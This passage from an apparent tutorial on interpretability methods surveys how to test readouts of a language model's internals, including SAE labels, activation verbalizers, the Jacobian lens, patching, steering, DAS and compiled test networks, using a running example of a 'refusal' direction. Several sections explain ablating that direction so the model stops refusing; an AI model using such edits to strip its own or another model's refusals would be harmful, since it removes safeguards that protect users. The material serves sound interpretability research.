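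Some directions keep part of their meaning. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27 percent of word-neuron pairs. About 6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice the share expected by chance if the two collections were unrelated.

The figure of 2.5 may not apply to the latents of a modern SAE, which differ from BERT's neurons, but the same test does. Suppose a labelling model named the engineer's latent "refusal" after reading chat transcripts. The engineer can run the latent on novels, court reports and product reviews, and have the model label it from each set without seeing the first label. If the passages from novels that activate it most are all apologies, "apology" may be the better name.

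### Predicting activity from the label

In the usual test of a stored label, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activity on new texts. For the label "city names", it might predict 0.1 for "visit" and 0.9 for "NYC". The label's score is

average over texts of corr(a(t), â(t))

where a(t) is the latent's actual activity on token t and â(t) is the prediction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured an average of 0.433 for labels stored on Neuronpedia, using 1,550 latents of Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of that size accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the model that makes the predictions, not from the labels.

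A simpler test, called detection scoring, only asks whether the latent is active somewhere in a text. It combines precision (the share of predicted texts that really activate the latent) and recall (the share of activating texts that the label predicts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.673 for the stored labels of an SAE for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.722 for those of SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These scores may be less good than they sound. If half the texts in a test activate the latent, a useless label that predicts activity on every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

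The score also depends heavily on which inactive texts the test uses. In an invented example, a latent responds only to the phrase "I'm sorry, but", and its label is "refusal". The test has 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones. Using the label, the predicting model picks 45 of the activating texts and 5 of the random ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The engineer then replaces the random texts with 50 refusals that contain no apology. The model picks all 50, so precision drops to 45/95 and F1 falls to 0.62. The label and the latent haven't changed, but the random texts were too easy to tell apart from the activating ones.

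Texts like these 50 are counterexamples because they fit the label but don't activate the latent. For the dashboard, the engineer could write about an airline that won't refund a ticket, a woman who turns down a proposal, and a court that rejects an appeal. If the latent doesn't activate on any of them, "refusal" is too broad a label. The engineer could also test the alternative label "danger" with dangerous requests that the model complies with, since a latent for refusal should not activate on those.

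Generation scoring automates part of this work. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers count how many activate the latent at all. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pepper and colleagues report a hit rate of 50.0 percent for stored labels. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rate was 50.8 percent for one SAE and 36.6 percent for another group. The second group had a detection F1 of 0.722, so labels can do reasonably well on detection and poorly on generation. A broad label scores this way because it covers most of the texts that activate the latent along with many that don't.

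In the 70-billion-parameter model's SAE, 51 latents shared the stored label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Pepper and colleagues examined one of them and found that only 2 percent of the texts written from this label activated it. The rate was 100 percent for texts written from the description "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". They chose this example because it was striking, but a label shared by 51 latents gives little information about any one of them.

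Generation scoring is lenient, since a single weak activation anywhere in a text counts as a hit. It also can't detect a label that is too narrow, because if a latent responds to all code and its label mentions only callbacks, every text generated from that label will still activate the latent.

### Can the verbalizer answer from the text alone?

A verbalizer's answer has no stored label to check, and it is harder to tell which source its information came from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged when someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A verbalizer that only conveys what the user typed gives the engineer no new information.

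The tests covered two methods, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes needs no training. It copies one token's activation from the target model into the verbalizer's prompt and repeats this at every layer of the verbalizer. A response counts as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer. LatentQA is a set of questions and answers about activations that researchers use to fine-tune a verbalizer. The fine-tuned verbalizer then receives the activations of all the tokens at one layer. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer were the same model or started as copies of it.

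The questions came from earlier work on verbalizers and were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the target reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to answer "dollar". As a baseline, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

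| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The trained Llama verbalizer beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). Extra information in the activations could explain this, but the test also favoured a verbalizer trained to answer briefly, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens.

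The verbalizer wasn't given the text, so it must have got at least the subject from the activations, and equal averages don't show otherwise. It is still unclear whether it decoded "dollar" from the activations or decoded "United States" and added "dollar" itself.

To test whether a verbalizer could work out the input text and answer from its own knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They applied it to Llama's activations at layer 15 and gave the reconstructed text, with the question, to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its average accuracy was again 0.64, so the activations preserve enough of the input for a verbalizer to answer this way. With only one token's activation, accuracy reached about 0.31 with the better of two reconstruction models. Patchscopes scored about 0.10 when it used the same layer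 and a single insertion point.

The engineer can run the same baseline on the dashboard in minutes. If a copy of the verbalizer given only the shed question also predicts a refusal, the verbalizer's prediction adds no evidence about layer 14.

### When the two models know different facts

A baseline can show that a test is too easy, but not where a particular answer came from. To trace answers to one model or the other, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues needed facts that only one of them knew. They invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people that the verbalizer never saw.

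In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so that somebody with a Japanese-sounding name might come from Japan. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the text-only baseline. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. The verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3 percent, and overall its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The verbalizer had been guessing from the names instead of reading the target's knowledge, which the first version alone would not have revealed.

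A third version used made-up names and attributes, and neither method got any answers right. The researchers then taught the verbalizer the invented facts as well. Finally, they paired a verbalizer that had been taught the facts with a target that had not. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

| Who knows the invented facts | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
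| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A faithful verbalizer would score zero in the last row, because the target doesn't store the facts. Instead, the scores are as high as when both models store them, so whether the target stored the facts made no visible difference. Lucky guesses probably raise the scores in both rows, since the facts taught to the verbalizer included at most ten possible answers per attribute.

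The zeros in the first row are less conclusive, because the target may know a person's favourite drink without representing it in the activations that the verbalizer received. When both models knew the facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so those activations may have contained little information about the facts. The last row doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying for a dashboard because the verbalizer attributed facts to a model that had never learned them.

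### Models that explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their "privileged access hypothesis" holds that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than another model trained to do so. They fine-tuned several models on pairs of latents and labels from Llama-3.1-8B, then scored the models' descriptions of new vectors by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

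| Model that writes the description | New latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.446 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 | 0.211 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, input matrix random at the start | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, input matrix aligned beforehand | 0.452 | 0.338 |

The target scored higher than Qwen and, on whole activations, much higher than a 70-billion-parameter model, which is nine times its size. It also scored slightly higher than the stored labels, which scored 0.433. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, did as well as the target. The 70-billion-parameter model receives the target's activations through a matrix that the researchers trained along with it. It did much better when they first aligned this matrix with the larger model's own activations than when the matrix started out random. The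 advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, as a closely related model does, and not from anything unique to the target.

In another task, the models had to predict how replacing one of a target model's activations would affect its output. With Qwen as the target, Qwen's predictions were exactly right in 64.0 percent of cases and Llama's in 54.1 percent. When Li, Guo and colleagues retrained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9 percent. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6 percent with the activation and 45.2 percent without it, and Qwen scored 41.7 percent. So at least half of each model's advantage over the other in predicting itself remained without the activation. In half of the cases the replacement didn't change the output, and a copy of Qwen has an advantage in predicting what Qwen normally says.

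The two studies are compatible because they use "privileged" differently. Li, Guo and colleagues compare one explainer with another, while Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ask whether an explainer reveals anything that the input text wouldn't. A model can be the best explainer of itself simply because the explainer has learned the same facts and habits as the model it explains. The test with invented people exposed this confound.

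The results for latents are harder to explain this way. A latent comes with no input text, so the explainer can't reconstruct a prompt and answer from it. The explainers had also been trained on tens of thousands of the target's own vectors, whereas the verbalizers in the other study had either no training or general training on questions about activations. This is decent evidence that a trained model can learn to read directions in activation space. It doesn't show that the explainer could report a fact it doesn't know itself, since an explainer that starts as a copy of the target already has all the target's knowledge. Researchers could test both claims by teaching the target new facts after making the copy.

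### A small adapter and its default answer

Pepper and colleagues avoid changing the verbalizer at all. They insert an activation h into an unmodified copy of the target, after passing it through a small adapter:

f(h) = αh + b

Training on pairs of vectors and labels sets only the number α and the vector b. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, these total 4,097 numbers, too few to store many labels.

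On new latents of Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter's descriptions had a hit rate of 69.7 percent, against 50.0 percent for the stored labels. Part of that gap comes from the procedure. The researchers selected from six candidate descriptions per latent for each method, but the six candidates for the stored labels were identical copies. Using the original label and five paraphrases instead raised the hit rate to 60.4 percent, so a fairer comparison puts the gap at about 9 points rather than 20. On detection, the simplest adapter reached an F1 of 0.760, compared with 0.701 for the paraphrases.

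The vector b is the same for every activation, yet it accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in predicting the labels' wording. Much of its contribution is probably style. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, its descriptions were in capitals too. They also inserted a vector of zeros, and the model still produced generic descriptions like those in the training data. An engineer can use the vector of zeros as a null control. If a verbalizer trained on safety labels outputs "refusal of harmful requests" for a vector of zeros, the same output for layer 14 is very weak evidence about what that layer represents.

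Without an adapter, the model's answers were fluent but often unrelated to the latent. For the latent about callbacks, the model described a small hill, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on how strongly the researchers scaled the vector.

Pepper and colleagues also tried to recover facts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter's descriptions included the unstated name for 91.0 percent of 500 such questions, compared with 56.4 percent for descriptions produced without an adapter. A question counted as a success if the name appeared in a description from any layer and token.

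A verbalizer that recovers "The Republic" from the activations can supply "Plato" itself, so this isn't clear evidence of privileged information. The researchers had kept only questions for which the model could name the link when asked directly, so a baseline with access to the text should do extremely well. Linear probes provide better evidence because they can't look up who wrote a book, and they still found the link in 85.6 percent of questions. That result isn't conclusive, because the probes' targets were text embeddings, in which a book and its author may lie close together.

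### Reading words without a second model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, remove the second model altogether. Their readout, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer l affects the model's final activations, and averages this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), for t′ ≥ t

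Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say. The matrix comes from the model under study, so there is no verbalizer to add its own knowledge. The list could still just repeat what is in the prompt, and several of the controls address this.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first at several layers. Across many trials, the target word almost never ranked first without an instruction. However, mentioning a concept could make it show up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. So if a system prompt contains the word "refuse", seeing that word in the list is only weak evidence that the model will refuse.

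Another control kept the passage fixed and changed only the question before it. "Adjective" appeared in the readout when the question was what part of speech would come next, but not when the model just had to predict the next word. The passage alone can't explain the difference, though the words "part of speech" in the question might.

Gurnee and colleagues also split each concept's vector into a part built from 16 of the lens's directions and a remainder. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and used each to replace one item, such as a sport, with another in the model's internal state. The first part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Because the parts were the same size, a difference in size can't explain this result. But the lens's directions are chosen for their effect on output words, so the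 first part had some built-in advantage in a test of output words.

Anthropic's own interpretability researchers did the work, and the company invited outside comment. Neel Nanda's response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), alongside those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He reports reproducing the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but is less sure of the finer details. He suspects that some of them have other explanations or won't hold in other models.

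The lens finds about 25 active concepts at a time. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that this count is too high because the lens can only name single tokens, and several tokens may describe one idea. In additional analyses, which Dehaene and colleagues discuss, Gurnee and colleagues found only about six coherent ideas across the layers.

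## Changing the activation and watching the output

All the checks so far only read numbers from the network. A refusal score can pass them all and still measure something that has no effect on the reply, because layer 14 may hold information that no later layer uses. To test whether the information affects the reply, the engineer has to change the activation during a run and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this an intervention.

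In ordinary runs, refusal is correlated with dangerous topics and apologies. In an intervention, the engineer keeps the text the same and changes one quantity inside the network, so any change in the output is caused by that edit.

To affect the reply, a hook has to change the original activation tensor during the forward pass, before layer 15 reads it. Renaming "refusal" to "compliance" or typing 0.05 over the 0.91 changes only the display. Editing a separate copy in the activation cache doesn't affect the reply either, because the later layers read the original tensor. If a dashboard has a slider marked "refusal", the engineer should first check that moving it changes the logits.

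### Ablation, patching and steering

Let u be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the layer 14 activation at the last token. The amount of "refusal" in h is the dot product h·u.

Ablation removes the signal. The engineer runs the shed question normally, runs it again with a hook that replaces h with

h − (h·u)u

and compares the outputs. This sets the amount to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. If ordinary prompts have an amount of about 5, it is safer to set it to 5, a variant known as mean ablation.

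Patching copies the signal from another run. The engineer runs the shed question (A) and stores its activation, then runs the recipe request (B) with a hook that replaces B's activation with

h_B + (h_A·u − h_B·u)u

The recipe request's activation now has the shed question's amount of refusal and is otherwise unchanged. A patch can also replace the whole activation, as in the earlier example with the Colosseum and the Louvre. The two prompts should differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested.

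Steering needs no second prompt. The engineer picks a strength α and replaces h with h + αu.

For example, take the activation h = (3, 4) and the direction u = (1, 0). Ablation gives (0, 4), patching from an activation of (5, 1) gives (5, 4), and steering with α = 10 gives (13, 4). Suppose the first coordinate never exceeds 6 in ordinary runs, and the model refuses when steering raises it to 13. The refusal shows that later layers can respond to this direction, but it is much weaker evidence that they respond to the values the model normally produces.

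### Controls for an intervention

The engineer should start with an edit that is certain to change the output, such as replacing the layer 14 activations with very large random numbers. If the reply doesn't change, the hook isn't working, and a null result from the same code is uninformative. This test should use a full batch, since a fault like the one with output[0] edits only the first prompt. An edit of size zero should reproduce the unedited run, apart from rounding.

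A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so an engineer using a steering vector of length 40 should repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. Refusals on 18 of 20 recipe requests mean little if a random vector typically causes 15.

The engineer also needs to test a behaviour that the edit shouldn't change. After the engineer ablates "refusal", the model should still add numbers and translate sentences as well as before. If it answers the shed question but gets half its sums wrong, the edit has probably done general damage.

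### Random latents can remove an answer too

An experiment that edits SAE latents also needs to edit similar latents for comparison. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built such a comparison for Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that take two steps to answer, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what the model's MLPs compute. They traced which latents influenced the answer, grouped them by how each responded to a few related prompts, and gave the groups names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

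They then tried to change the model's answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's. They multiplied the contributions of the Indiana latents by −2, amplified the Minnesota latents by up to 20 times, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul.

One control used random latents from outside the named groups, with the same number from each layer. Another took the most influential latents, regardless of their labels, until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer.

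| Task | Labelled latents | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled latents had more chances to succeed, because Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap, but only the best of three random draws and a single set of influential latents. With every group included and a fixed strength of 20, the labelled latents still succeeded far more often, on 31.4 percent of state capitals compared with 4.6 percent for the random ones. The 4.6 percent is hard to reconcile with the 0.7 percent in the table, because the best of three draws can't succeed less often than the average draw. The two figures may come from different scoring rules.

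The best evidence for the names comes from shuffling them. For the Dallas prompt, a person had already picked and named 22 latents, which redirected the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names among the same latents and again tried seven combinations, the answer never changed to Austin. The shuffled sets had less influence on average, which may explain part of the difference.

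The results are very different if one measures only whether the old answer disappeared. With every group included at the fixed strength, the labelled latents removed it in 64.4 percent of swaps between authors, and the random latents removed it in 88.1 percent. The random latents also removed it more often for founders and painters. So if an engineer ablates the "refusal" latents and the model stops refusing, that is weak evidence for the label, because ablating random latents might do the same. The evidence would be stronger if amplifying the "refusal" latents made the model refuse to give a recipe.

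Neither control matched how active the latents were. Multiplying a latent's contribution changes the activation less if the latent was barely active, so a random set could have received smaller edits. Those edits can't have been negligible, given how often the random latents removed the old answer. For the dashboard, the engineer could choose random latents from the same layer with about the same activity on the same prompt.

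### A patch that wakes a dormant direction

An edit can pass these controls and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction.

In a simplified version of their example, an MLP activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the shed question and −1 for the recipe request, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but a positive value would make later layers produce a refusal. The model's real refusal signal travels through the residual stream, bypassing this MLP.

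Now the engineer patches from the shed question, (1, 0), into the recipe request, (−1, 0), along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two dot products with v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now positive, and the model refuses to give a soup recipe.

| What the engineer patches | Patched activation | Refusal |
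|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

The difference between the prompts comes from the first coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, while the effect on the output comes from the second, which they call dormant. A search for the most effective direction can easily find a mixture of the two, and they prove that an equal mixture has the largest effect.

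They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier researchers had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use that position to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

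Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits each patch removed:

reduction = 1 − (gap after the patch) / (gap before the patch)

A reduction above 100 percent means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

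| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction from DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, the direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part, which can't influence the output, was removed, because that part supplied the difference between the prompts. Such parts are easy to find in the MLP because its 3,072 coordinates feed into only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the three main name-picking heads don't read, and the direction kept nearly all its effect without it.

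Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights. They took only the change that the patch caused in this MLP's output and added it to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect seems to have depended more on the MLP's place in the network than on anything the MLP had learned.

They got similar results with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, while patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can rewrite a fact by editing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

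### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary activations vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct description of how a model represents something may include those directions too.

Their main argument uses a tiny network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

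0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the one that really carries the signal. Wu and colleagues apply the test for illusions to its direction, (0, 0, 1), by removing the part that can't affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remaining part changes it only to 1.8. They conclude that the test rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept.

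The 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. In fact, patching along the rescaled vector gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect.

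That doesn't fix the test, because the supposedly illusory direction, which mixes the first two values, then passes too. The tiny network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part and rescaling always leaves that direction. The example can't show whether the test works in a larger model. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the coordinates can swap the two directions.

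Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and they interpret this low rate as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, Alpaca, the rate was around 85 percent. But several heads in GPT-2 carry the position signal, so one component can have a real effect on the logits without changing many answers. The patches did change the answers in the experiments with facts.

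Researchers still disagree about what such a direction reveals. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely because, they argue, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

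For the refusal dashboard, the engineer wants to know what the model does in an ordinary run, so the result of patching the whole activation matters. If replacing an MLP's entire activation has no effect, a direction inside it may be useful for steering but is poor evidence that the MLP normally carries the refusal signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead, and using more than a direction's effect on the output to check its role.

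### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers also use DAS to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They write the algorithm with named variables, and DAS looks for a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own set of dimensions. They then swap the values in one variable's dimensions between two runs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

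A rotation is a fairly restrictive map, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible maps can fit an algorithm even to random networks. A random network's activations usually still differ from one input to another, so a flexible map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the predicted output. The accuracy could therefore be perfect even if the network never computes that variable.

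The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests the restrictive version on a BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, including sentences with "not". The proposed algorithm had one variable for negation and one for the relation between two key words.

| Condition | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, proposed algorithm | 0.87 to 0.95 |
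| BERT with random weights | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled predictions | 0.51 |
| Trained BERT, random variables | 0.50 |

The experiment also randomized the trained network one layer at a time, starting from the output. Randomizing the final classifier barely changed the accuracy. Also randomizing the last layer reduced it to 0.68, and it fell to 0.55 once the randomization reached layer 9, where DAS was applying its edits.

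These results are reassuring for rotations, but the random BERT may be an easy control to beat. It scored 0.333 on the task, which on this metric is the score for always giving the same one of two equally common answers. A patch can do little to change the output of a network that always gives the same answer. In the GPT-2 experiment, only the MLP was random, and the trained layers after it could still turn a patch into a different name. The researchers who developed DAS had also found that accuracy on random networks rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input.

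The post tested only obviously wrong algorithms and suggests testing plausible but wrong ones as a harder test. For the dashboard, that could mean comparing an algorithm that has a variable for "refusal" with one that has a variable for "danger".

### Features of the activations and features of the model

An intervention needs something to edit, and many researchers take their directions from an SAE. Apollo Research's post argues that these may be the wrong units. The argument has four steps:

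1. Activations contain patterns that the model doesn't use.
2. An ordinary SAE learns from the activations of one layer, without information about what later layers read.
3. The simplest description of the activations can differ from the units that later layers use.
4. An SAE's latents may therefore be features of the activations and not of the model.

The first step doesn't require unusual data like the curve in the earlier example. Suppose a model uses ten neurons to approximate x², and later layers use only one direction in the space of those neurons' activations. The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation, but an SAE can't distinguish them from the one that later layers use.

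Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs two active latents to describe an object by colour and shape, but only one if it has a latent for each combination. SAE training favours few active latents, so an SAE with four latents will learn "blue square" as a unit, even though the model has no such unit.

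Commenters on the post tested and disputed parts of this argument. One tried the x² example and found that the principal components didn't describe the network helpfully, though the second came fairly close to x². Another recovered the right direction by analysing the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each neuron. This result supports the argument, because gradients contain information about later computation that the activations lack. It also suggests using gradients as a remedy, and the post itself recommends methods that use gradients or several layers.

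Another commenter objected that SAEs can sometimes find latents that work in combination, and Apollo Research agreed. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, having one latent for each colour and each shape requires six active latents, while having one for each colour-shape pair requires nine, so an SAE would learn the separate ones. But the model might still use the combined ones, so the latents an SAE learns don't establish which ones the model uses.

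A third commenter thought the examples showed ways to go wrong but didn't justify the claim in the post's title that this kind of interpretability "may be doomed". The commenter argued that each layer's activations are a good place to start, because the model constructs them and they contain the information needed for its prediction. That seems fair, but the activations also contain information that isn't needed, and the SAE can't separate the two by itself.

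Changing activations only partly shows whether a latent is a real unit in the model or an artifact of the tool. Adding a "blue square" latent would change the output even if the model represents blue and square separately, because the latent's direction contains both. To test whether they are separate, a researcher can change only the colour to red and see whether the model treats the object as a red square. A latent that seems to stand for "refusal" may also combine refusing with locks. The researcher can add it while the model processes a recipe request and see whether the model refuses, starts writing about locks, or does both.

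### When nothing happens

A model that normally uses the refusal direction may still refuse after the engineer ablates it, because other parts of the network can compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that normally dormant components can take over when researchers ablate another component. Researchers studying GPT-2's name task also found backup heads, which act somewhat like the heads that normally pick the name.

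Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry". A backup head adds nothing while the first head is active, but adds 2.5 when the first head is ablated. Ablating only the first head therefore lowers the logit by 0.5, so its role looks minor. Ablating both heads lowers the logit by 3. Ablating the first head while holding the backup at its value from the run without ablation also lowers the logit by 3, because the backup can't compensate.

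Compensation is one of several possible explanations. The model may have copied the refusal signal to other tokens, where later layers can still read it, or the ablation may have removed two contributions that normally cancel. The refusal may also have been so likely that a large drop in its logit left the text unchanged. The engineer should therefore compare logits as well as replies. A null result carries more weight if the edit known to be effective works in the same code and the logits stay the same even when the engineer ablates the direction at every layer and token.

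## Planting a signal whose origin is known

Suppose the engineer searches a model for a refusal signal and finds nothing. The model may have no such signal, or the hook may have copied the wrong tensor. A positive control, which runs the same analysis where a signal is certain to exist, helps the engineer distinguish between these explanations. The engineer can test intervention code in a similar way, by making an edit that is certain to change the output.

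A readout is hard to verify because nobody fully knows what an ordinary trained network computes. To get around this, researchers have tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features, written a network's algorithm by hand, altered training data so that a model has to use a particular clue, and trained models to keep secrets.

### Networks with a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold variables from the program, is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 otherwise. The next attention layer averages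 is_x over the text so far and writes the result to frac_prevs.

A researcher can therefore mark a readout right or wrong. A readout that shows the running fraction before that attention layer is wrong, because until then each token's vector contains no information about the other tokens. The variable is_x is harder to test for, because a probe for "x" works even before the first MLP has computed the variable. At that point the probe is reading the token's identity from the input coordinates, which is real information but not is_x.

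Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, with mostly zero weights and separate coordinates for every variable. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a second network to turn compiled weights back into programs, and more than 70 percent of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer coordinates. A compressed model that sorts numbers was still nearly always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to encode each number's target position differently, so the program no longer described the model's computation exactly. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar".

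Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a network to follow a known algorithm. During training, they replace a variable's value in the program with the value it takes on another input, make the matching swap in the network, and penalize the network if its output differs from the program's. With this training alone, components with no counterpart in the program could still affect the output, so they also swap those components' activations and penalize any resulting change in the output.

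Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their 86 networks to compare five methods of finding a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. A method called ACDC, which edits activations, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in the new networks, possibly because the researchers trained them to a perfect score. Part of ACDC's lead may therefore come from the way the circuits were planted.

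### Clues that a model has to use

Earlier tests altered the data. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared methods that highlight the important parts of an image and concluded that some were more likely than others to highlight less important parts. Such tests depend on the model using the planted signal. If both the foreground and the background of a picture predict its label, a model can ignore either one.

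To solve this problem, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) gave bird photographs random labels, then altered only those with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a model could do better than chance only by using the alteration.

Of the 100 models trained, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 percent. For these models, a good saliency map should put nearly all its weight on the altered region. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69 percent of its weight there, while a random map would have put 40 percent.

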